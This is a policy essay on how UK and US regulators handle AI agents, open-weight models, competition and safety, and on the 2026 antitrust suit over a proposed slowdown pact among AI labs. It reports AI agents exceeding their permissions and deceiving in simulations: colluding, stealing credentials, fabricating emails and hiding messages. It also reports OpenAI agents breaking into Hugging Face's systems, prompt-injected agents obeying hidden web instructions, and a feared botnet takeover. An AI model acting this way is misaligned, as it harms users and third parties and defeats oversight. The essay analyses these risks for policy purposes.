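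The CMA had issued guidance on AI agents in March to prepare for such products. In a statement on launch day, the CMA (2026) repeated the guidance's main message that consumer protection rules apply to agents as they do to any other product. It also gave a good reason for taking special care, namely that suppliers of agents will always know far more than their customers about how the product works and what could go wrong.

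Meta had told the CMA about its launch plans some weeks earlier, and the two had been discussing them since. The CMA wanted Meta to comply with consumer law when offering Muse and to reflect customers' legal rights in its terms. It also set out what it expects from anyone who supplies a personal agent. The supplier should describe accurately how the agent works and tell people about its risks when they sign up. When people choose whether to give the agent more access or freedom to act, the supplier should explain what may happen if they do. People should be able to control the agent easily, and the terms should not surprise them about who is responsible if something goes wrong.

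The CMA said Meta had changed its terms to make them fairer to consumers. Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) points out that the CMA did not say which clauses had changed, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta made a real concession.

The contract terms for an AI agent can improve safety without a regulator examining the model. Suppose an agent books a £900 non-refundable flight for the wrong month. If the terms make the customer responsible for everything the agent does, the customer loses £900 and the company has little financial reason to prevent the next mistake. A term that left some of the loss with the company would partly compensate the customer and give the company's engineers a reason to add a confirmation step.

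In the most ambitious sentence of the statement, the CMA said that suppliers must keep customers' safety, security and interests "at the heart of design", both before and after launch. In 2023 the CMA had said it looked at safety only through "narrow lenses". It is now telling a developer to build for safety, which sounds like the work of a safety body.

The CMA derived the requirement from the general duties to treat customers fairly and act in good faith, and did not claim a new power. It set no limit on how often an agent may make a mistake and named no test that an agent must pass. If Meta considered Muse safe enough and the CMA disagreed, the CMA would probably have to show that Meta's design fell below professional diligence, and it would need technical evidence to do so. A supplier also owes the duty only to its customers, not to anyone else an agent might affect.

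Some of the risk in these products comes from how companies earn money. *AI and Consumer Markets*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes a concern that a business could design its agent to steer people towards whatever benefits the business. If an agent recommends a washing machine because the shop pays a commission, the customer may never know that a better one was available. A consumer regulator is well suited to this problem because it has spent decades dealing with hidden advertising and biased price comparison, while AISI has no particular expertise in consumer products.

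The CMA also suggested that people check their settings, think about how much autonomy to allow and perhaps start slowly. In joint tips with the ICO, it told them to find out when the agent needs their approval. This is sensible, but people use agents to save time. Approving every step carefully may save them little time, and they lose most of the protection if they stop reading the requests.

Muse is now on sale, and the CMA says it will closely review how Meta presents it and how it works in practice. CMA officials can sign up and try it themselves. The DRCF regulators have opened an online form where people can report problems with Muse or other agents. The form should bring in plenty of evidence about wrong purchases and confusing settings, but it will bring in less about biased recommendations, since people can't report bias they haven't noticed.

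### One agent, four regulators

The form covers privacy and payments as well as consumer rights because one task can involve all four members of the DRCF. For example, a customer might ask an agent to find a cheaper broadband contract, switch to it and pay the first bill. If the agent's maker has lied about how the agent compares prices, that is a matter for the CMA. The ICO may be interested in the agent reading old emails to find the current contract. The payment could concern the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and Ofcom regulates the broadband companies.

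The regulators had started preparing a year before Muse arrived. The DRCF's *Call for Views* (2025) asked developers, businesses and researchers about the future risks and opportunities of agents, with answers due in November 2025. The replies and a series of industry meetings revealed a worry that agents were developing faster than anyone could check them. The law firm Wiggin reports that the DRCF suggested releasing new capabilities in stages, so that people could monitor them in real time. Businesses asked for common standards across the regulators.

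The DRCF published its foresight paper, *The Future of Agentic AI*, on 31 March 2026, with a section on the four regulators' remits. Some of the behaviour it described would interest a safety body at least as much as a consumer regulator. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) lists agents that fixed prices, colluded with each other, stole other users' credentials, fabricated emails and hid messages in ordinary text. Researchers saw all this in simulations, which are weak evidence of how often agents do such things in real use, but some of the models were already on the market.

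The paper divides the risks into "amplified" and "novel" ones, according to the law firm Ashurst. Agents amplify familiar problems such as poor cybersecurity by acting quickly and at scale. One novel risk is "action bundling", in which an agent takes several legal and commercial steps at once without showing them to the user. This is awkward for consumer law, which largely assumes that a person sees an offer, considers it and decides. In the broadband example, the agent might make six decisions for the user's one.

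As with chatbots, several companies may share responsibility for one agent. According to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, the paper gives each of them a role, from emergency controls at the model's developer to oversight by the company that deploys it. British regulators will not accept "my agent did it" as a defence, so a shop can't blame its software, but that rule doesn't settle which of the companies a customer should sue.

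On 30 October 2026 the four regulators used DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) to explain how existing law applies to personal agents. On 16 November they wrote to the Chancellor, the culture and business secretaries and the minister for AI. The DRCF (2026) says the letter updated ministers on this joint work and set out what the regulators expect from firms.

The regulators also complained that, although some firms had come to them early, engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). The passage named no companies. Meta had spoken to the CMA at least some weeks before its launch, but a few weeks isn't long for officials to examine a product that can spend people's money.

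KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026) summarises two published accounts of the letter. According to these accounts, the regulators asked firms to meet their legal obligations before launch, put safeguards in place against fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations, and assess later changes to the product against the same requirements. Banks and telecoms companies that make deals with agent providers still have their own duties to customers who use an agent. The regulators announced no new rules, so a firm that approached them late would break the law only if its product broke existing rules.

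The members' powers differ most before a launch. The FCA requires a licence for many financial activities, and operating without one can be a crime. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports the FCA's warning that a technology firm can't avoid this requirement by calling itself a mere provider. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses social media platforms as well as financial firms and technology providers. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) explains that the regulator is mainly concerned with agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. An agent that only describes savings accounts may not need a licence, but an update that lets it open one could change that.

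Neither the CMA nor the ICO has such a licence to refuse. In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), its chief executive, Paul Arnold, announced that Meta had agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, which will let the ICO examine the technology and users' feedback as Muse develops. Arnold also said that "users and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. This requirement protects some people whom consumer law would not, such as a friend whose private messages an agent reads in somebody else's inbox.

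Ofcom's work on agents themselves seems to be at an earlier stage. The DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*, an account of an event in Parliament, reports that Ofcom planned to research how AI affects telecoms customers, many of whom already have poor experiences with simple chatbots.

The arrangement works because each regulator brings its own law. The DRCF is not a legal entity, so it can't investigate or fine anyone itself, and it can't take on a problem that falls outside all four remits. Loosemore gives the example of AI agents that use public services on a citizen's behalf. The regulators have concentrated on consumers, and nobody senior in government has said how agents may use these services, though an agent that gets a benefits claim wrong could hurt somebody more than one that buys the wrong product.

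The AI Security Institute (AISI) is not a member of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). This matters when a criminal hides instructions on a web page and an AI agent that visits the page obeys them. The agent could buy something, leak an email or empty an account, so three of the DRCF's four regulators might investigate afterwards. AISI tests frontier models but can't order anyone to fix them, yet it may be the public body best able to judge whether a developer could have prevented the attack. The DRCF could consult AISI without making it a full member, but a regular arrangement would be better than looking for the right official after an attack.

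### Where the protection runs out

Consumer law protects consumers, but many of the people whom AI might harm are not consumers of the product. If an AI agent floods a small restaurant with false bookings, the restaurant has no contract with the agent's maker and saw none of its advertising. The victims of an AI-assisted cyber-attack have even less connection to the maker.

The FTC's interest in reputational harm suggests that a regulator can interpret "consumer" somewhat broadly. Evolv sold to schools, whose pupils were the people at risk. But both inquiries began with a product already on the market. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test, there was no sale, no advertisement and no user for a consumer regulator to protect. The same problem arises with any model a company uses only for its own research. A model sold only to approved business partners,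 as Claude Mythos 5.1 was at launch, is also largely outside consumer law.

Another weakness of consumer law is that it usually acts after the fact. Regulators generally can't fine a company for a misleading claim it hasn't yet made, and an order to correct an advertisement doesn't undo an injury. This delay is often tolerable for hallucinations or bad shopping advice, because the first mistakes are small and officials can learn from them. But if a model could help somebody cause mass casualties, the first serious mistake may do that harm before officials can learn from it.

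Defenders of consumer law can reply that it exists now, whereas Britain has been waiting for a frontier AI bill since 2024. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to rule that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $164 billion, so the theoretical maximum fine would be around $16 billion. The threat of a fine probably helps explain why Meta was willing to discuss its terms before the launch, even though the CMA had no power to delay it.

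This reply is strong for harms to users in Britain but weaker elsewhere. The AGCM can fine a company at most €10 million, which would hardly affect one of Meta's size. The FTC generally can't impose a civil penalty for a company's first unfair or deceptive practice unless the company has also broken a specific rule or an earlier order.

Even in Britain, the CMA has to choose its cases. It opened its first investigations under the new powers in November 2025. Two days later it published a strategy that promised "tough enforcement where it really matters" and help for businesses that want to comply, as Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2025) reported. The strategy also aims to promote growth. An agent that overcharges a million people could prompt a million complaints, but an undiscovered security flaw may prompt none until somebody exploits it.

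AISI could help the CMA with that second agent. If AISI's testers hijacked an agent advertised as secure, the CMA could treat the advertisement as misleading and demand a correction or a fix. This would need no new statute, but AISI would have to share the result, which could make companies less candid with it. Companies could also protect themselves from such cases by promising less. If regulators check only the safety claims that companies choose to make, the most careful developers will face the most scrutiny, and those that say nothing about security will be harder to catch.

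## Open-weight models: when more competition may mean more risk

A consumer regulator can usually tell a company to fix its product, but the developer of an open-weight model may be unable to comply. Anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, so the developer can correct the version on its own website but not the downloaded copies. Yet open-weight models also give customers an alternative to a few large suppliers, and much of competition regulators' work is meant to create such alternatives. These models are therefore a hard test of whether one public body can decide about markets while another decides about safety.

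### What open models do for a market

Most companies cannot afford to train a leading foundation model, but adapting a published one can be cheap. A small software firm can download an open-weight model, train it further on medical letters and sell the result to clinics without asking Google or OpenAI for anything.

In 2024 the CMA heard that businesses may start with a closed model, which they pay to use on the developer's computers, because it is ready to use. Once they know what they need, they may switch to an open model to cut costs and stay flexible. Switching also removes the risk that the developer will withdraw the version they built their product on. Customers who stay with a closed model can gain too, because their supplier knows they could leave.

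These benefits last only while developers keep releasing open models. The CMA noted that many of the most capable ones came from large technology companies or well-funded start-ups, any of which can stop releasing them. Mistral, a French developer, published its first models openly but released its newest ones in 2024 under paid licences. The CMA was concerned about an "open first, closed later" pattern, which could lock in customers who had relied on the free version.

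The competition argument for open-weight models is convincing in theory, but nobody has measured the benefits well. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, found that five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. But it found few studies of such models' economic effects, so it drew on estimates for open science and ordinary open-source software.

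### Why safety bodies worry

The developer of a closed model keeps it on computers the developer controls, so it can filter requests, watch for abuse, ban users or withdraw the model. One developer told the CMA in 2024 that criminals can more easily strip the safeguards from an open model, retrain it for harmful uses and run it on their own hardware, where nobody can monitor them. That developer, which the CMA did not name, may have had a commercial interest in saying so, but AISI now makes much the same point.

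Removing an open-weight model's safeguards can take minutes, according to an August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press. It describes how Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. The answer may not have been a usable recipe, so this is better evidence that the safeguards were gone than that a novice could make the virus.

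Encouraging the release of a dangerous open-weight model is a much worse mistake than delaying a harmless one, because officials can't recall a model once its weights are public. A three-month delay only deprives customers of three months of extra choice.

But keeping models closed also has safety drawbacks. The NTIA, the American government agency that advises on telecoms and internet policy, warned in a report that restrictions on publishing weights could slow research into AI safety and into how models work inside, and could push investment and talent towards countries with looser rules. Researchers and AISI can examine an open model without its developer's permission. That solves the problem of access described earlier, but only after the release, when it is too late for AISI's findings to affect the developer's decision to publish.

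### What the regulators said about the trade-off

The CMA addressed open models in its April 2024 update. The government had acknowledged their benefits for innovation, transparency and accountability, but said it had to balance these against the risks. The CMA replied that open and closed models both carried risks and needed effective technical and policy safeguards. It said it would be concerned if the market stopped sustaining a range of models, including open ones, and customers had less choice as a result.

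The CMA treated safety as outside its direct remit, so it left the government to balance safety against competition. That is a reasonable division of work, but the CMA had already favoured open models on competition grounds. The law firm Linklaters observed in *Oops AI did it again* (2024) that these models could clearly raise safety risks, and that how anyone would resolve the tension was "far from clear".

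Three months later, leaders of competition authorities in the EU, Britain and the United States signed a *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024). It set out three principles: fair dealing, choice, and interoperability (different companies' products working together). The regulators promised to scrutinise closely any claim that interoperability requires sacrifices of privacy or security. They also wanted to act before risks became "entrenched or irreversible harms", by which they mainly meant market power and unfair treatment of consumers. They did not discuss open weights or severe AI risk, so they did not consider that opening a market could itself be irreversible.

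In a joint article for the DRCF in March 2025, the CMA and the ICO said that they favoured neither open nor closed release, and that firms could choose between them as long as they obeyed the law. A developer that publishes a model trained on personal data should consider that it will lose control over later uses. It may rely on a licence to restrict those uses, but it must show that the restrictions work in practice. The two regulators could be neutral because they were considering data protection, competition and consumer law. But a company's decision about how to release a model capable of serious cyber-attacks also affects people who have no say in it.

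Parliament returned to the subject in November 2026, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed weak safeguards for irreversible releases among the gaps in Britain's rules. The committee was especially concerned about Chinese open-weight models, which it called easy to adopt and difficult to control once released. Because these models are cheap, businesses across the British economy could come to depend on them. A competition regulator would normally welcome the low prices and rapid adoption that worried the committee.

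### Open-weight models in late 2026

The best open-weight models now come mostly from China. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable. Some need specialised hardware, while other open models are small enough to run on a personal device.

Most recent measurements of the dangers of open-weight models concern hacking. In July 2026, AISI found that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the best open model's lag at the long end of AISI's newer range.

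The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the model with a closed Anthropic model from June on three simulated company networks. The two did about equally well, though neither completed AISI's hardest test.

Anthropic restricts access to Mythos so that it can monitor and block dangerous requests, but Moonshot can't do this for copies of Kimi running on other people's computers. Kimi did not refuse any of AISI's cyber tasks, so the testers did not need to remove any safeguards. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42 to run. The attacks were simulated, so we can't infer how often they would succeed against real companies,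 but at $42 an attacker can afford many failed attempts.

The best closed models have improved in the meantime. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had described how two OpenAI models, tested with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into a better-defended simulated network in every completed run. If the gap between closed and open models stays the same, anybody will be able to download a model with similar skills within months. AISI regards the gap as advance notice, and companies can use the time to repair their systems.

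*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that the urgent danger is AI that improves itself inside the leading closed laboratories. Current open models aren't capable enough to do this, and smaller developers lack the computing power to use them for it. The author discloses that he works for a company that serves open models. The argument is reasonable for the risk of losing control of AI, but it is a weak response to AISI's results on hacking, because an attacker doesn't need the best model.

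British regulators could not have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi's weights in Beijing. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that governments can still use export controls after developers have lost control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Hardware may be one of these. The largest models need more of it than most people own, so a safety regulator could set conditions for the companies that rent it out. Those conditions would not stop a criminal group with enough hardware of its own, or affect small models.

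Hedlin wants the United States to build safer open models of its own, since developers will otherwise use Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues similarly for giving American open-weight developers a legal safe harbour. Both suggest that a strict rule on domestic developers may only change which country's models people download, an effect a safety body could easily miss.

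### A model of developers in a race

The dispute over open weights is part of a wider one about whether competition makes developers careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of how it might.

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

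A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each win half the time if both choose s = 0.5.

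If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.005 on average. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster 0.01 more likely, which loses it 0.005 on average. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to change its level of safety, and the risk of disaster stays at 50%.

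With three more teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so the same cut loses a team 0.002 but still gains it 0.005. Every team therefore keeps cutting until s reaches 0.2, where the gain has also fallen to 0.002 and the risk of disaster is 80%.

With n teams, safety in this case is s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Extra teams reduce safety because each team is then less likely to win, and so has less reason to care how safe its own victory would be.

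More information also raises the risk in this example. The risk is 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when teams know only their own capability, and 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when they know everyone's. Both formulas require µ to be small enough, which it is here.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% |
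| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

When all the teams know how capable the others are, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. If it is barely ahead, it has to take nearly every safety shortcut.

The results depend heavily on the assumptions. In the case without information, halving the enmity to 0.5 leads two teams to choose complete safety, while five still run a 60% risk. But if teams know only their own capability and µ is 10, so that skill matters much more than shortcuts, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

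The 50% and 80% figures depend on a race with one prize, in which every precaution slows the team down and only the winner can cause a disaster, so they aren't forecasts. In that race, the teams choose their safety level once, and there are no customers, courts or regulators to punish a careless team. Real developers release products every few months, and one that comes second can still earn billions. A company that sells agents to banks may also gain more business from better security than it loses.

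Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge, but the CMA exists partly to stop mergers between close rivals. An official who took the model literally would approve a merger between two leading developers because it would leave fewer competitors, and the CMA would probably want to block it for that same reason.

Under the model, open weights could be good or bad for safety. If publishing weights helps other teams catch up, the leader's advantage shrinks, leaving it less room for caution. But publishing may also lower enmity, because teams lose less from another team's win when they can use the winner's work.

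In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) proposes a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public, and believes this would slow the race. It might, because being first would be less profitable. But it would also give those models to criminals, a danger that Armstrong and colleagues left out. And Gold would exempt internal models, so companies could keep racing in private.

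### How competition might make AI safer

Customers want products that work, and some will pay extra for reliability. The CMA noted in 2024 that Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had all promised to cover certain legal claims against customers of their AI products, after businesses worried about copyright. The companies had found they could compete on legal protection as well as capability. If hospitals or banks asked for proof that an AI agent resists hijacking, developers would probably compete on that too.

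Buyers can't reward the safer of two models if nobody has compared them, and the CMA's own evidence suggests why that comparison may be missing. People in the industry told it that requests from clients and investors gave developers strong reasons to be open about performance and accuracy, but that there was no equally strong pressure to be open about their models' weaknesses. One also said that good standard tests were expensive to build, and that firms might not want to build and share them.

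AISI could help by publishing a ranking of how well models resist misuse. Buyers could use it to choose between models, and it wouldn't tell developers how close the race is. In the racing model, teams usually become less careful when they learn about one another's capabilities, but that result doesn't cover information about safety. AISI would have to keep the details of any weakness private until the developer had fixed it.

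A second argument for competition is resilience. The CMA warned in 2024 against depending on a few large firms in sectors such as finance, healthcare and defence. If every British bank used one company's model, a single fault could stop payments across the country. If banks used several independent models, a fault in one would do less damage.

Having many suppliers protects against a shared failure only if their models are independent, and open weights can make it hard to tell whether they are. If twenty suppliers have all adapted the same open model, one hidden flaw could affect every product. A competition regulator that counted only companies would miss this and might consider the market healthy. Safety testers might find the flaw without knowing how much of the economy relied on the model. The regulator and the testers would need to combine their information.

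Concentrated power is a danger in itself. A company with a long lead could take the time to be careful, but everyone else would have to trust it to do so. Vestager and colleagues feared that a few firms would gain "outsized influence" over how AI develops. A government would also find it harder to punish a dominant developer for bad conduct, since it might rely on that company for defence and public services. A merger might ease competitive pressure for a year but leave the government with a supplier it can't replace.

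Recent events offer some support to both sides. In September 2026, Anthropic committed itself to letting outside evaluators work inside the company and asked governments to require the same of every other frontier developer. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours, according to Gold. If customers rewarded such precautions well enough, Anthropic would have had less need of a law that bound its rivals. But companies can also ask for rules because smaller competitors will struggle to follow them. (Whether developers should be allowed to agree among themselves to slow down is a separate legal question.)

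Anthropic's launch of Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests may be another sign of haste, although the company has not explained it. But competition clearly doesn't remove every precaution, since AISI was able to test OpenAI's newest models with their cyber safeguards off, presumably with OpenAI's help, during some of the fiercest competition the industry has seen. None of these cases isolates the effect of competition, so a regulator would be unwise to base a general policy on them.

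The most plausible reading is that competition improves the kinds of safety that buyers can see and weakens the kinds they can't.

### When each body should ask the other

The CMA doesn't need safety advice for most of its work. It could give publishers more control over Google's AI summaries, or make it easier to switch between chatbots, without asking AISI whether a model can write malicious code. If every remedy needed a safety review, companies would use the delay to protect themselves from competition.

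The CMA should have to ask for safety advice when a remedy would irreversibly spread a dangerous capability. An order to publish a model's weights is the clearest example. An order to give rivals unfiltered access to a frontier model could have a similar effect, since they might copy what it can do. Advice alone may be too weak for such orders. If a safety regulator with the right powers existed, it should be able to block the release of weights, while leaving the CMA free to find another remedy, such as access through the developer's own filtered service.

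The CMA would also need advice when a developer that used to publish its models stops. A company might do this because its latest model is dangerous, or because it has enough customers and now wants to charge them more. Outsiders can't tell these motives apart, and a company may have both, so the CMA should check the safety claim with AISI, as it would if a dominant developer refused rivals access.

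Costly permanent rules weigh most on small firms, as the CMA warned, so a safety body should ask for market advice before it sets them. One answer is to apply such rules only to models above a certain level of capability, which would spare most small firms. A start-up that builds a model above that level should still have to test it, because the model is just as dangerous whoever builds it, but the government could pay for the tests.

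Open developers also can't comply with some rules written for closed models. A duty to monitor every user or to withdraw a model after an accident would amount to a ban on open weights, even for models that pose very little danger. The CMA asked in 2024 for rules that did not burden open models disproportionately. A safety body might still want a ban above some level of danger, but it should adopt one deliberately, not as a side effect of other rules.

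Market advice would also protect the safety body from lobbying. In 2024 a House of Lords committee warned that open and closed developers were each seeking rules that suited them. Its recommendations, reproduced by the law firm Burges Salmon, included better governance and transparency at AISI to guard against capture by industry. Closed developers have a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger of open weights, and open developers have a commercial reason to play it down. AISI's researchers can test the technical claims, but CMA officials have more practice at working out who would profit from a rule.

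None of this should delay the response to an emergency. If testers find that a model can help somebody cause mass casualties, a safety regulator should act first and consult the CMA about the market afterwards. Ordinary advice also needs deadlines, because a developer can publish a model's weights before the advice is ready. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights the month after it released the model, and AISI's comparison came out the month after that.

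## The 2026 dispute over AI companies agreeing to slow down

Competition regulators can leave most questions about dangerous AI to other bodies, but not when rival developers agree to improve their models more slowly because they think the models are becoming dangerous. Part of a competition regulator's job is to stop rivals from jointly holding back their products, but here the companies give safety as their reason. In September 2026, the heads of four American companies made statements close enough to such an agreement that some customers sued the companies.

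### From an essay to a lawsuit

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argued that developers could reduce catastrophic risks by testing models jointly, sharing information and pooling resources. But he thought antitrust law, as Americans call competition law, might deter them even when cooperation would clearly help. In 2026 Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause in AI development. That June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent one.

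Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face's systems. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

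Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would follow Anthropic in letting outside evaluators work inside it. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had, but he did not want to stop companies from training models.

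Agreement among the companies was the legally awkward part. Amodei wrote that the government did not have to join the companies' talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly responded favourably the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

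Altman was less worried about the law. Two days after the essay, he said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption, a law or official waiver that lets competitors make agreements antitrust law might otherwise forbid. A day later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, as Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

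On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They filed the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying subscribers. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which made the subscriptions less valuable. They want the court to forbid the agreement and award treble damages (three times the loss they can prove).

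The plaintiffs rely on executives' statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They wrote that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work.

They use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. If courts accept this argument, other companies may stop asking openly whether a safety discussion is lawful, because anyone who later sues them could use the question as evidence. That is a bad incentive if the government wants to know what developers are discussing.

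The plaintiffs object only to the companies agreeing among themselves to slow down, which the plaintiffs call a "shortcut." They accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that all of them may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They don't allege that the companies invented the danger.

The subscribers' hardest task may be proving an agreement. Under American law, rivals can behave alike or respond to one another's announcements without having agreed to anything. Musk may endorse an essay simply because he shares its author's opinion. Lehane's statement is better evidence because it describes joint work, but companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down. The subscribers must also show that they lost something, though the companies were still releasing new models that autumn.

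### What American law allows rivals to agree

The plaintiffs rely on section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Almost every contract restrains somebody, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints, and they have two main ways of identifying them.

Some agreements are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them outright. If two bakers fix the price of bread, a judge won't ask whether the price was fair or why they did it. This rule usually applies to price-fixing, rigged bids and deals to share out customers, because courts have seen enough of these to know that they almost always do harm.

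For most other agreements, courts use the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for example by letting them create a product that neither could build alone. The plaintiff can then try to show that the companies could have got the same benefit with less harm.

To defend an agreement to slow down on safety grounds, the companies have to show that it benefits competition, and preventing a disaster isn't obviously a benefit of that kind. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* in 1978.

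The society's code of ethics forbade engineers from competing on price. A client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society said the ban protected the public, because engineers who won work with very low bids would be tempted to cut corners, and people might die if a badly designed building or bridge failed.

The Court rejected the defence without deciding whether low bids made bridges dangerous. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that companies cannot defend a restraint "based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable", because Congress had already chosen competition as the general rule. He thought that letting every industry with a potentially dangerous product claim an exception would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". An industry that believes competition is unsafe can ask Congress to change the law.

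Amodei's argument is uncomfortably close to the engineers'. He wrote that commercial incentives can produce a "race to the bottom" that makes AI more dangerous, which is also the concern behind the mathematical model of racing teams. The companies can point out that the engineers banned price competition on every job, however simple, whereas developers could limit an agreement to their most dangerous models. They can also argue that an AI model may be able to hurt far more people than a bridge. But the Court's reasoning did not depend on how many people a bridge might kill, so a larger danger may not change the outcome.

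The ruling leaves room for agreements that help competition work. Stevens accepted that a profession's ethical rules may regulate and promote competition, and a rule against deceptive bids would be an example. Developers can also argue that safety is part of a product's quality, though this argument is stronger for safeguards that customers want than for those meant to stop a customer from building a weapon.

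### Three agreements under the same law

Under American law, the companies' chances depend heavily on what they agree to do.

Suppose Anthropic discovers that criminals are getting past its safeguards by splitting a malicious request into harmless-looking pieces. It tells OpenAI and Google, and each company decides for itself how to respond. This is probably lawful, since the companies are still competing and all their products may become safer. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC took a similar view of sharing cyber threat information, and Congress exempted it from antitrust law the next year. The main danger is that the companies also reveal their commercial plans, for example if an engineer mentions that the fix will come with a new model in March.

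In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a bill to remove the remaining doubt for AI. It would create a narrow antitrust exemption for developers that share threat information, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. Semafor's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier that year. But when the subscribers sued in September, they could still argue that Congress had enacted no exemption. The Banks–Schiff bill would reassure cautious legal departments, but sharing threat information is the kind of cooperation that least needs protection, and the bill would not cover an agreement to slow down.

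A common testing standard is a little riskier. Suppose the companies agree on one way to measure whether a model can help somebody grow a pathogen, and publish their results. Courts would normally apply the rule of reason, and the companies would have a good defence, because buyers could then compare models.

The risk is that companies design a standard to keep a competitor out. In 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wires, were worried about competition from plastic, so they recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its electrical code. The proposal to allow it failed by 394 votes to 390. A plastic manufacturer sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to give the steel makers antitrust immunity. Closed AI developers could exclude open-weight models in the same way, by writing a test that only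 a company with full control over how its model is used could pass. The developers would be safer, legally and otherwise, if they let outsiders help write the standard and left each company to decide how to act on its own test results.

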